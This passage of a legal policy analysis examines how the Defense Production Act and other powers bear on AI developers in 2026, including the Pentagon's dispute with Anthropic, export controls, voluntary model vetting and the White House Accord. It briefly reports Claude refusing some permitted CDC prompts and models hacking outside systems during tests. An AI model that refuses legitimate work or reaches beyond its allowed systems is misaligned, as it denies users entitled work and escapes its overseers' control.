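The government's other route would be an allocation order. Section 101 lets the president allocate services "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary. Rozenshtein thinks those words somewhat favor the government, and he quotes Charlie Bullock, who had defended the reporting rule, as saying that neither side had "a slam dunk". Anthropic also could not refuse an allocation order on the grounds it has for refusing a rated order. The president would not have to make the findings described in section 101(b), because the Pentagon would be taking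 a copy for itself and leaving the civilian market alone.

That route has two weaknesses. Officials have used allocation to direct scarce goods, and interpreting the word "conditions" to let them cancel a seller's restrictions on a buyer would be new. Commerce's rules also treat allocation as a remedy for cases where rated orders cannot meet defense needs, and Hegseth had just told Amodei that he had many other vendors. The Pentagon could have argued that only Claude was good enough, or that current operations already depended on Claude, but Hegseth's remark would have been evidence against it.

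Anthropic's best constitutional objection to an order under the act would have concerned Hegseth's motive. Lin held that the company's public arguments about its limits were protected speech and that the government had punished it for them. Anthropic could have made the same objection to an order accompanied by posts about "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling". It would have been much harder to attack an order on that ground if the government had issued it quietly, with evidence of military need.

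### A retrained model

The third demand would be for a change to the model itself. Claude's training can make it refuse requests that no contract forbids. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, using the commercial version, found that Claude refused some of its prompts, and Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem. If Anthropic were unwilling to remove refusals about weapons or surveillance, the government would have to order it to train Claude differently.

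Rozenshtein thinks such a model looks much more like a new product, and the technical evidence in Lin's case supports him. Anthropic cannot patch Claude like ordinary software. It has to train a new model to replace the old one, and the Pentagon tests the new model before approving it.

It is disputed whether the act covers products a company does not make. Baker reports that the Federal Emergency Management Agency and the Department of Homeland Security have said it does. He doubts it, because Congress would have had to say so clearly and did not. The major questions doctrine supports his view, and Rozenshtein notes that the Supreme Court had recently used it against Trump's emergency tariffs. The government's strongest textual argument is that the act defines services to include the "development" of a critical technology item. Retraining a model is development in the ordinary sense, but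 judges might be reluctant to find such a large power in a definition.

The nearest precedent is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software that would unlock iPhones. The government relied on the All Writs Act, which lets courts issue orders in support of their other powers. A magistrate judge in New York refused to issue the order because Congress had chosen not to confer that authority. The Defense Production Act gives the government a stronger legal basis, since Congress wrote it to compel production. But the Apple case shows that a judge may still be reluctant to make a company build something that defeats its own product.

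The demand for retraining also raises a First Amendment question that the other demands mostly avoid. If choosing how a model responds is an editorial decision, forcing Anthropic to train out the model's objections would compel the company to express values it rejects. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated some of platforms' choices about content as protected expression, but several justices doubted how far the principle goes. Rozenshtein calls the question unsettled. A model's refusal to pick a bombing target is also less obviously expression than a website's choice of which posts to show.

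Even if the government ordered Anthropic to retrain Claude, it could not make the company's researchers stay and do the work.

### Who should set the limits

The Pentagon's strongest argument is about democratic control. Congress and the president decide what the military may do, and voters can replace them, while a company's executives answer to nobody outside the company for the limits they set. Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche said in April that "military authority and operational control" do not belong to "a tech company", CGTN reported. If every supplier wrote its own rules, a commander would have to know which missions each model could be used for. Michael said Anthropic had told the Pentagon in December that officials would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. The Pentagon also feared that Anthropic might build its views into the model without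 saying so. According to Lawfare, the government argued at the July hearing before Lin that such undisclosed guardrails could endanger soldiers and civilians.

The act gives the Pentagon some support. As Congress intended, a steelmaker cannot refuse a rated order because it opposes the war.

Anthropic's strongest argument is that a manufacturer knows how its product fails. Amodei told Michael in January that the proposed limits came from the company's understanding of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes" and that it was not second-guessing how the Pentagon ran its operations. A company that sells a part rated for a certain load can refuse to certify it for twice that load without claiming a veto over military operations. On this view, the limit on autonomous weapons is closer to a safety specification than to a policy, and the Pentagon would be unwise to compel a supplier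 to ignore its own tests.

The reliability argument is much stronger for autonomous weapons than for surveillance. Anthropic told the Pentagon that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, which is a reliability problem. But it mainly argued that the surveillance would be wrong even if Claude did it well, and a company has no special expertise on that question. The reliability argument also weakens as models improve, and the Pentagon does its own testing before it approves a model.

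The Pentagon's argument also fails to establish that Anthropic must take part in military operations. It shows only why the company should not run them, which Amodei had never claimed it should. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported that Anthropic's lawyer told the D.C. Circuit that the government can decline to buy a model it dislikes. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The principle of civilian control creates no duty to sell unless a statute does, and Title I was the only statute Hegseth mentioned that might.

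Rozenshtein argues that Congress should write the rules for military AI. If it had passed limits on autonomous weapons and surveillance, Anthropic could have sold Claude for any lawful use with fewer worries about what "lawful" allowed. That would also have met the Pentagon's objection, because elected officials would have set the limits.

### A threat that no court tested

An order under the act would have reached a court quickly. Because a willful refusal is a crime, Rozenshtein expected Anthropic to comply under protest and immediately seek a temporary restraining order, which judges can sometimes grant within days. The Pentagon would then have had to defend its reading of Title I in public, which the threat alone did not require. Rozenshtein wrote that Hegseth "just needs the threat to be credible enough to change behavior". Baker had made a similar point years earlier about authority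 that officials hold in reserve.

On that measure the threat failed with Anthropic, which kept both limits. Its effect on other developers is harder to judge. Several had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work before the ultimatum, and Elon Musk's company xAI had done so for classified work, so the threat cannot explain those decisions. It did bring a statute with criminal penalties into a contract negotiation, and it forced Anthropic to plan for an order whose legality was uncertain. Bloomberg Law's *The Cold War Era Law at the Center of Hegseth’s Anthropic Threat* (2026) put the company's value at $380 billion.

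An administration can try to use the act to loosen AI safety restrictions as well as to oversee developers, which matters for anyone who wants to base AI oversight on it. Section 4.2 of Biden's order had asked developers to report their safety measures, and Republicans had called that overreach. A Republican administration then threatened to use a more coercive part of the same law to make Anthropic loosen restrictions it had adopted partly for safety. Both administrations relied on the phrase "national defense", and no judge decided whether it covered either use.

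The government can also still threaten to use the act. Lin's March injunction left it free to take any lawful step it could have taken on February 27, and her August ruling dealt with the posts and the designation. Congress has started to respond to the designation. According to *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026), a defense spending bill for next year would bar the government from labeling a domestic company a supply chain risk for declining contract terms. The provision would amend the law on supply chain designations and leave Title I unchanged.

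## Checks on new models in 2026 and the powers behind them

Within three months of the Pentagon's threat against Anthropic, other officials wanted to examine new AI models before release, but they did not use the Defense Production Act. The order, framework and accord that followed are all voluntary for companies. When the administration forced a model off the market in June, it used export controls.

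### The spring debate

The debate began with Mythos, a model that Anthropic announced in April and withheld from the public because it could find and exploit software vulnerabilities. Anthropic gave it to a small group of companies and, after negotiations with the White House, to the federal government. The UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, found that Mythos could with some reliability carry out a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a person 20 hours. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that the White House was preparing to become a gatekeeper for the most powerful models, 15 months after Trump had set out to free the industry from government constraints.

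In May, large developers agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) assess their models before release for cybersecurity, misuse and other national security risks. The agreements depend on the companies' consent. Officials were not blocking releases, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government*, though the reviews could still affect how and when a model reached the public.

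The White House planned to add a review system by executive order. Trump was due to sign it on May 21 but rejected the draft hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Opponents feared that a "voluntary" review could turn into licensing, slow American developers and let China take the lead. One source told reporters that Trump "just hates regulation". Lawfare considered the abandoned plan about as mild as a serious government response could be. On June 2 Trump privately signed a scaled-back version.

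### Executive Order 14409

The Federal Register published the order as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Trump cited only "the Constitution and the laws of the United States" as his authority. His order does not mention the Defense Production Act, which Biden had named as the basis for his reporting requirement.

Section 3 gave the Departments of the Treasury, Defense and Homeland Security 60 days to set up a classified benchmark of how well AI models can hack and a voluntary framework for early government access to models. The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which is part of the Defense Department, uses the benchmark to decide which models are "covered frontier models". The framework lets developers ask whether a model under development qualifies, and then give the government access to it for up to 30 days before they release it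 to "other trusted partners". Developers and officials together choose these partners, which are companies such as operators of critical infrastructure, and they get the model before the public does.

The order does not state what officials should do with their 30 days. A legal analysis in Just Security cited press reports that the aim was to find and fix vulnerabilities before release. The benchmark measures only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not qualify, although Biden's reporting duty covered both risks. The Congressional Research Service sees this as part of a wider shift from AI safety, such as training models to follow human values, toward security against threats like cyberattacks.

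The order lets the Director of the NSA both set the threshold and decide which models cross it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objected that this leaves nobody with the relevant expertise to catch a mistake. It proposed that the Pentagon bring in federally funded research centers as independent assessors, and that the National Institute of Standards and Technology publish criteria for trusted partners. Bringing in the centers would add time to a review that lasts at most 30 days, though they already hold Pentagon contracts and have secure facilities.

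A developer that declines to take part faces no penalty under the order. Section 3(c) adds that nothing in the section authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This gives developers limited protection because it restricts only how officials may read section 3. Another clause preserves every power that agencies hold under other laws, so an agency that can block a release under one of those laws may still do so.

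The Congressional Research Service warned of gaps if major developers stayed out, if the criteria were too narrow or if 30 days proved too short. It also expected participants to face probing questions about their models' design, training data and red-team results. Officials may therefore get the red-team results that Biden demanded under the Defense Production Act, but only from developers that volunteer.

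### June's export controls and August's framework

The week after Trump signed the order, the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and its publicly available version, Fable 5. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, described the measure as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5. But the controls forced Anthropic to withdraw the models from everyone, presumably because the company could not reliably tell which users were foreign. They lasted 18 days, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*.

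On June 26 OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would initially release its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of government-vetted entities, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, criticized the lack of preparation and called the result an "opaque, almost vibes-based system" for approving models, in remarks that PYMNTS reprinted.

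The administration finished the voluntary framework in early August and decided not to publish it. It covers general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models", according to the Center for American Progress. A source told Fortune (2026) that a covered model must also be closed-source and pose a national security risk, but that officials had not clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". Only a handful of companies attended the briefing. Smaller and open-source developers worried that customers would prefer closed models that appeared to have the government's approval.

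Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported that the framework places no restrictions on open models after their release. One source said companies cooperate to stay in the government's "good graces". Lawmakers criticized the administration's strategy as "ad-hoc", according to *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026).

Adam Conner calls this arrangement a "de facto AI model licensing system". In October, he asked in *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) which models the framework covers, who may read it, and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The Center for American Progress had similarly concluded that the June export controls made the framework "voluntary" in name only.

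The evidence for that conclusion is circumstantial. The controls came before the framework, so the administration cannot have imposed them to punish a company for staying out of it. But developers had just seen the government take a model off the market, and a company deciding whether to volunteer would reasonably consider that. The matter is hard to settle because the framework is secret, so outsiders cannot check whether it cites the Defense Production Act or any other statute, or what it provides for a developer that refuses.

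### Could a president make vetting compulsory?

A month before the order, policy researchers Ball and Frazier examined whether a president could require developers to submit their models. In *Kicking the Tires* (2026), they considered the Defense Production Act, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) and the Communications Act of 1934. They briefly dismissed the last two because courts would probably reject the stretched reading that either would require.

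They examined the Defense Production Act more closely and still found it an unlikely basis for vetting models. They described Title VII, which contains section 705, as a "potpourri" of provisions that mostly help to administer the rest of the act. They argued that a president would struggle to justify vetting a model with little direct connection to a specific defense effort, and concluded that forcing a developer to disclose a model "does not fit neatly into any DPA authorities".

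The conclusion is sound for a full vetting system, but it does not distinguish the power to require a test from the power to stop a release. The candidate laws differ on each power.

| Legal power | Could it require a test? | Could it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|
| Section 705 of the Defense Production Act | It reaches existing results; a new test is doubtful | No |
| Title I rated order | It could buy access so that officials run their own tests | No |
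| Title I allocation order | No | Only on a reading that no court has accepted |
| IEEPA | No, beyond records of foreign dealings | For foreign users, after the president declares an emergency |
| Communications Act | No | By closing networks in war or under threat of war |
| Export controls | Possibly, as a condition of a license | For foreign users, and in practice sometimes for everyone |

Ball and Frazier underrate section 705. Biden used the act to require only reports of test results, though they write that he required testing. The reporting requirement is narrower and fits the section's wording well. Inspecting an unreleased model would be harder to justify. Even if a court allowed it, section 705 has no waiting period, so the developer could release the model during the inspection.

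A rated order might give officials access to a model sooner than Ball and Frazier suppose. A company may refuse a rated order for something it does not supply, so a developer could refuse one for a model that nobody outside the company has used. But developers now give early versions to selected partners, as Anthropic did with Mythos. Once a developer has sold such access, the Pentagon could argue that the developer supplies the preview and order the same access, with priority. The developer could still insist on its regular terms, which might forbid some kinds of testing. The government would also get the model at the same time as the partners, whereas the June order was meant to give it access first.

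Under IEEPA, the president must declare an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad, and may then block dealings in which foreign countries or nationals have an interest. A president could use it to cut off foreign customers, but it gives him no obvious power over a release to Americans. Congress also exempted "informational materials", and a developer would surely argue that a model's outputs qualify. The relevant power in the Communications Act is presumably section 706, which lets a president close wire communication facilities after proclaiming a war or a threat of war. Using it to take a model offline would mean shutting down the network that carries the model, along with everything else on that network.

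In June the administration used export control law, which was not on Ball and Frazier's list. Export controls apply when a company releases controlled technology to foreigners, including some in the United States. The government can refuse a license or attach conditions, so it could in principle withhold foreign access until a developer had let officials test the model. A developer could avoid the requirement by serving only verified Americans, but few companies could afford to. For a company that sells worldwide, export controls come closer to compulsory vetting than anything in the Defense Production Act.

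Ball and Frazier preferred a voluntary process in which developers would give CAISI two or three weeks with a model before general release. If CAISI found that the model exposed critical infrastructure to attack, it would alert the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, whose director could draw on a federal response fund to help public and private organizations find and fix vulnerabilities. The agency can use these powers only when a "specific significant incident is likely to occur imminently". They think the mass release of a model like Mythos would qualify. That is debatable, since a release raises the odds of many attacks without making any particular one imminent. The fund pays for defense, so the developer could still release the model on schedule.

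### The White House Accord

On September 29 Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. The Accord calls for four layers of control at companies that train and deploy frontier models, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

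- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems

The internal controls cover more dangers than the NSA's benchmark does. They are also meant to keep models from hacking outside systems, which models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had done or nearly done during tests earlier in the year.

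The Accord creates no legal duty, and its text sets no consequences for ignoring it, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. The text mentions that laws or regulations may eventually make sense. Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei called it "a start", while Sacks treated the matter as largely settled.

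A company that ignored the Accord would break a promise to the president. If it had told customers or investors that an outside auditor was checking its controls, it might also face a claim under consumer protection or securities law.

The Defense Production Act could still matter to the Accord because section 705 covers records that a company already has. If the six companies keep their promises, each will have an auditor's report on its controls, and BIS could demand a copy under the act. Under the Accord, each report goes only to a committee of the company's board.

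### Section 708 and agreements among competitors

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards for AI safety. Competitors that meet to set rules for their industry risk breaking antitrust law. Eight days before the signing, a lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of illegally coordinating to slow AI development, possibly harming paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Trump's signature does not give the companies immunity, because the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940) that informal approval by officials does not excuse an antitrust violation.

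Section 708 of the Defense Production Act sets out a formal kind of approval. The statute requires these steps:

1. The president finds that conditions "may pose a direct threat to the national defense or its preparedness programs".
2. A Senate-confirmed official consults the Attorney General and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), and gets the Attorney General's permission to approach companies.
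3. The official announces each meeting in the Federal Register at least seven days ahead and chairs it. Antitrust officials take part and receive a verbatim transcript, and interested members of the public may attend unless the subject is sensitive.
4. Once the companies have settled on terms, the official certifies in writing that the agreement is necessary and sends a copy to Congress.
5. The Attorney General finds in writing that no less anticompetitive agreement would reasonably achieve the purpose, and that doing without one would not either.
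6. The agreement takes effect for up to five years. Participants can carry it out through more detailed "plans of action", which need the same approvals, while the antitrust agencies monitor them.

A participant later sued under federal or state antitrust law can raise the agreement as a defense. It must prove that it followed the statute and stayed within the agreement's terms. The defense fails if the participant acted in order to violate antitrust law.

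The federal government used this procedure during the COVID-19 pandemic. In March 2020 Trump delegated the power over medical supplies to the Secretaries of Health and Human Services and Homeland Security. FEMA held a public meeting in May and published an agreement on August 17 that let manufacturers and distributors share information and coordinate the supply of critical health goods. Later plans of action covered products such as protective equipment and test kits. Even in a recognized emergency, the process took almost five months, longer than developers now take between some models.

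Under Executive Order 13603, a department head who holds other powers under the act can sponsor such an agreement, so the Secretary of Commerce could propose one for AI developers. The government does not appear to have done this, and the idea has had little discussion. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) surveyed ways to let developers cooperate and named section 708 as a subject for future work.

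The need is clearest for a joint pause in development. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed that developers test models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would pause work on it and notify the others, and everyone with a similar model would also pause until the danger was under control. In June 2026, after Anthropic said it would probably slow down if its rivals verifiably did the same, Felstead (2026) took up the legal question in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* Courts usually treat an agreement among competitors to limit output as illegal whatever the reason. Features that would make a pause work, such as binding commitments, verification and penalties for leaving, also help to prove that an agreement exists. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, the Supreme Court rejected public safety as a justification for engineers'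 ban on competitive bidding.

Section 708 answers that problem because Congress has already accepted that national defense can justify an agreement among competitors. It would also protect companies from private plaintiffs and state claims, which federal agency guidance cannot do. Yet most proposals in 2026 did not rely on it. AI companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption to allow a coordinated slowdown, and the administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Senators tried to add an AI exemption to the defense bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). The antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) mostly opposed any exemption and preferred agency guidance. One objected that weighing safety against competition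 is beyond the agencies' expertise.

That objection has less force under section 708. The sponsoring official decides whether an agreement is needed, and the Attorney General decides whether a less restrictive one would do, a judgment close to ordinary antitrust work. The practical objections are harder to answer. A researcher who finds a dangerous flaw cannot wait for a notice in the Federal Register before calling a colleague at another company. Just Security's article on antitrust also criticizes existing procedures as too slow, and supports a bill that would protect such calls without prior approval. The government also has to initiate any agreement under section 708, and this administration has shown no wish to sponsor a slowdown. Companies that did not join, including foreign ones, could carry on as before.

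A defense against distillation would suit section 708 better than a pause would. Distillation means training a new model on the outputs of another company's model, and American developers accuse Chinese laboratories of doing it on an industrial scale. Chris Meserole, who heads the Frontier Model Forum, testified that US models once led foreign ones by 12 to 18 months and that distillation had helped cut the lead to between four and six months. To spot these campaigns, companies need to compare suspicious accounts and patterns of use. The Forum's members have discussed how to identify distillation, but fear of antitrust law has kept them from discussing how to counter it. A president could easily call distillation a threat to national defense, and an agreement to counter it would not have to limit anyone's output. An agreement to limit releases so that rivals have less to copy would raise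 the same problem as a pause.

### Securing the companies themselves

Theft is a related danger, since a foreign government that stole a model's weights would not need to distill it. In November, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argued in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* that Washington must treat the security of frontier developers as a national security responsibility, not a business decision for the companies. The administration had already taken some steps in this direction. A national security memorandum that Trump issued on June 5 told defense, energy and intelligence officials to work with industry on protecting data centers and advanced AI, according to the Congressional Research Service. It also directed officials to make the most advanced models broadly available to national security staff.

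The Defense Production Act fits the protection of models from theft more easily than it fits safety testing. Section 705 covers questions about how a developer guards its weights. Title III could help pay for secure facilities or hardware if the president found a shortfall in something essential to national defense, and a priority rating could put a data center ahead of other customers for security equipment. All three uses depend on linking a developer's security to national defense, and that link is much clearer for a stolen model than for a harmful answer from a chatbot.

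None of them would require a developer to adopt a particular safeguard. A company could take the subsidy, report its weaknesses truthfully and leave them unfixed, unless the government had made fixing them a condition of the subsidy or of a contract.

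## Expiry, lapse and renewal of the act

Most of the powers described so far will expire on December 11, 2026, unless Congress extends them. It has done so three times since November 2025, each time by less than a year and most recently by 72 days.

### What ends on the sunset date

Section 717 ends Titles I, III and VII on the sunset date, apart from a few provisions that Congress made permanent. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) lists these provisions, which are sections 104, 707, 708 and 721 of the act. The list does not include section 705, which the government would use to question AI developers, or section 101, which it would use to place rated orders with them. Both therefore expire, except for the energy power in section 101(c), which Congress protected separately.

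| Provision | What it does | After the sunset date |
|---|---|---|
| Section 101 | Rated orders and allocation | Ends, except for energy |
| Section 104 | Bars wage and price controls that Congress has not approved | Continues |
| Title III | Loans, purchases and subsidies | Ends for new deals |
| Section 702 | Defines "national defense" and other terms | Ends |
| Section 705 | Compelled information | Ends |
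| Section 707 | Protects companies that comply with orders under the act | Continues |
| Section 708 | Voluntary agreements among competitors | Continues |
| Section 721 | Review of foreign investment in US companies | Continues |

An AI reporting duty under section 705 would probably end at the sunset date, because Congress named the provisions that outlast that date and left section 705 out. A government lawyer could argue that the duty continues for two more years. Section 705 lets the president collect information while the act is in effect and for two years afterward, and the two-year provision would mean nothing if the section expired with the rest of the act. But some parts of the act never expire, so by that reasoning the act is always in effect and section 705 is permanent.

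BIS never finished its 2024 reporting rule for AI developers. If the rule had been in force when the act lapsed from October 1 to mid-November 2025, the quarterly notice for October 15 would have come due when BIS had no clear power to demand it. The rule would have stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations, and the duty to report would probably have resumed in November, but the next notice would not have been due until January 15. The six-week lapse could therefore have left officials without a regular report for six months, unless BIS sent a special survey.

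A developer that had refused to answer before October 1 could still have faced prosecution, because a general federal law preserves penalties incurred under a temporary statute before it expires. If section 705 had ended, refusing during the lapse would have been lawful. Congress could have backdated the renewal, but the Constitution would have barred it from punishing those refusals.

If the act had lapsed, developers willing to keep reporting would have lost section 705's secrecy rule for survey answers and the legal duty that overrides their nondisclosure agreements. They would have had to rely on other secrecy laws, such as the Trade Secrets Act, and a customer could have sued them for handing over material covered by a contract. Section 707 might not have helped, because it protects companies that comply with an order, not companies that volunteer.

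Two of the surviving provisions matter for AI. Section 721 lets the president block a foreign purchase of an American company if the purchase threatens national security, after a review by the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States. A foreign purchase of a frontier developer would therefore still be subject to review during a lapse. The government could also still sponsor an agreement among developers under section 708, although the act's definition of national defense would have expired. A court would probably borrow the old definition, but a company relying on the agreement as an antitrust defense would have to argue that point too.

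### The two lapses

The Congressional Research Service counts at least 53 renewals of the act between 1950 and August 2026, or about one every 17 months. Some lasted five years, like the one in 2014, and others about a year, like the one in 2008. In the past 40 years Congress has let the act lapse at least twice, from October 1990 to August 1991 and from October to November 2025.

The act's first lapse covered the whole of the Gulf War. In January 1991, days before the bombing began, President George H. W. Bush signed Executive Order 12742, which used other statutes, including a section of the Selective Service Act, to give military orders priority. The Commerce Department's rules for rated orders still cite the executive order. The armed forces therefore have another legal basis for priority orders when the act lapses, but an AI reporting duty has no obvious alternative.

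The first lapse also removed the power to review foreign investment, which Congress had added to the act in 1988. When Congress renewed the act in August 1991, it made that power permanent, which required deciding that the power was too important to lapse periodically. This is the best precedent for keeping AI reporting in the act while exempting it from the sunset clause.

The 2025 lapse ended the government's authority to place new rated orders under the act outside energy, to make new Title III deals, and to compel answers under section 705. The Pentagon could have used its fallback authority for military orders, but a civilian program run by Homeland Security had less to rely on. The lapse coincided with a government shutdown that would have halted much of the same work anyway, so it is hard to tell how much the lapse itself stopped. It did not affect AI reporting, which Trump had already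 ended in January 2025.

On November 12, 2025, Trump signed the law that reopened the government. It funded most agencies until January 30, 2026, according to U.S. Congress' *Public Law 119-37* (2025), and that date also became the act's new end date. The White House's *Congressional Bill S. 1071 Signed into Law* (2025) records that Trump signed the annual defense authorization on December 18. That law moved the act's end date to September 30, 2026.

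### The December deadline

Congress next extended the act in a stopgap spending law. The Senate passed the law 90–6 and the House 370–48, and Trump signed it on September 2 (Smith, 2026, *CR Funds Agencies at FY 2026 Levels Through Dec. 11*). Section 2004 of the law (Congressional Record, 2026) replaces "September 30, 2026" with "December 11, 2026" in section 717 of the act. Congress changed nothing else in the act, which would otherwise have lapsed four weeks after the signing.

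The September law wrote the Defense Production Act's expiry date, December 11, into section 717 itself, so extending the act requires a separate clause. For some other programs, such as federal flood insurance, the law used whatever date it set for government funding, so a later funding date extends them automatically.

Cohen (2026) reported in *BGOV Budget* that negotiators still had no deal on government funding on December 7. The next day Representative Tom Cole proposed a new stopgap, the *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), to fund most agencies until March 19, 2027. The House also released the annual defense bill, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Either bill could renew the act, since Congress renewed it through a stopgap in September and a defense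 bill the December before. But unless one of them changes the date in section 717, the power to question AI developers ends on December 11 even if the government stays open.

Some members of Congress wanted a longer renewal. In June, Representative Gary Palmer proposed extending the act to September 30, 2031, in a one-sentence amendment to the defense bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, 2026).

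Short extensions make it harder to base AI oversight on the act. BIS took more than seven months to go from its AI survey to a proposed rule, about three times as long as the current extension. Officials can still start such a rule because Congress usually renews the act in time, but a developer's lawyers can reasonably advise waiting to see whether it does.

### What the House bill would change

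The DPA Modernization Act of 2026 (H.R. 7688) would extend the DPA's expiration date to September 30, 2031. The House Committee on Financial Services approved it 41–0 on April 15, but by mid-August nobody had introduced a companion bill in the Senate. A five-year renewal would give an AI reporting rule time to go through public comment, take effect and produce several years of reports before the act is next due to expire.

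The Congressional Research Service reads the bill as allowing Title I only in a declared national emergency, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. The U.S. House of Representatives' *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), as Representative Warren Davidson introduced it in February, seems to impose a narrower limit. It adds the emergency condition to section 101(b), which restricts only control of a material's general distribution in the civilian market. The Pentagon routinely rates contracts without an emergency, and a committee trying to strengthen defense production probably would not have voted unanimously to stop that.

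Under the Congressional Research Service's reading, the Pentagon would need a declared emergency before it could send Anthropic a rated order for Claude. Under the narrower reading it would not, but a civilian cap on the chips that developers use for training would need an emergency as well as the findings that section 101(b) already requires. The cap could last only a year, plus one extension of up to 180 days. Title I was never well suited to limiting AI development over the long term, and that time limit would rule out using it for this purpose.

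Neither reading would restrain a determined president very much. Presidents declare emergencies on their own authority and can extend them for years, as they have with the 2015 cyber emergency that Biden's AI order cited. But the bill requires that the power be used "to address" the emergency. A cap on training models that are good at hacking could address a cyber emergency, while a cap meant to stop models from deceiving users probably could not.

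A smaller edit in the bill might matter more in a dispute like Anthropic's. Section 101(a) covers orders that the president deems "necessary or appropriate" to promote the national defense, and the bill deletes "or appropriate". Hegseth's remark about his many other vendors would make it awkward to call an order for Claude necessary. But the bill keeps the word "deems", which leaves much of the judgment to the president.

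The bill raises the maximum fine for refusing a demand under section 705 from $10,000 to $100,000, and does the same for officials who leak confidential answers. BIS's proposed AI rule implied about 330 hours of work a year for each company, which would cost a developer about $330,000 at $1,000 an hour. If each missed quarterly notice counted as a separate offense, refusing all four would cost at most $40,000 under the present law and $400,000 under the bill. The maximum fines would then exceed what a company saved by not complying, but they would still be too small to worry a company with a valuable secret, which has more to fear from the prison term.

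The bill would also stop the president from using section 705 to obtain sensitive personal information. Developers' records of misuse often identify the people who attempted it, so BIS could ask how many users had sought help with a weapon but probably not who they were. This limit seems reasonable for a survey power, since investigators can seek names under criminal law.

The bill would add "public health emergency preparedness and response activities" to the definition of national defense, which could help oversight more than the parts of the bill that mention technology. To justify asking whether a model could help someone make a pathogen, BIS had to point to foreign adversaries and non-state groups. Under the new definition, it could cite preparation for an epidemic, whoever caused it. The bill would not similarly help with questions about fraud or about models that resist human control.

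#### A committee that would study AI

H.R. 7688 would create a Subcommittee on Emerging Technology within the Defense Production Act Committee, an interagency body that Congress set up in 2009. The subcommittee would choose which technologies to cover after considering AI, semiconductors, biotechnology and three other fields. It would analyze how these technologies affect activities essential to national defense and how agencies and companies could use them to "improve efficiencies, encourage innovation, and address supply chain gaps".

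Members could interpret "effects" to include the danger a model poses to power grids or hospitals, and ask BIS to survey developers about it. But the Congressional Research Service's summary mentions no power for the subcommittee to demand information or set standards, and the parent committee's record is discouraging. In 2009 Congress told the president to appoint an executive director, but no president did, and Congress dropped the requirement in 2014. The new bill avoids that problem by giving the post to the director of the Office of Management and Budget, whose office already reviews BIS's questionnaires.

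The subcommittee might matter most in court. A company that invoked the major questions doctrine would argue that Congress never considered AI when it wrote the act. The government could answer that Congress had since listed AI among the technologies that bear on national defense. The company could reply that Congress had considered AI and provided only for its study.

#### Ownership, subsidies and waivers

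A government can also gain influence over a company by owning shares, because shareholders vote and large ones often get a seat on the board. The bill would keep the government's share of any company below 15 percent. It would let the government invest under section 303 only if the company could not raise equity from private sources "on commercially reasonable terms", and would make it sell its shares as soon as commercially feasible.

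Those limits would all but rule out a stake in a leading AI developer. Investors were eager to fund Anthropic when Hegseth threatened it, and at its reported value of $380 billion, a 15 percent stake would have cost $57 billion, nearly twice the Pentagon's entire request for the act in fiscal 2027. The limits would matter more for smaller firms that make specialized chips or security hardware, where the government could buy a useful stake. The government would lose some influence, but the limits would reduce the risk that it profits from a company whose safety it oversees.

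The bill also limits subsidies to a year at a time, with a possible renewal of up to 180 days. If the government paid a developer to secure its model weights and required good security in return, that requirement might last only as long as the subsidy.

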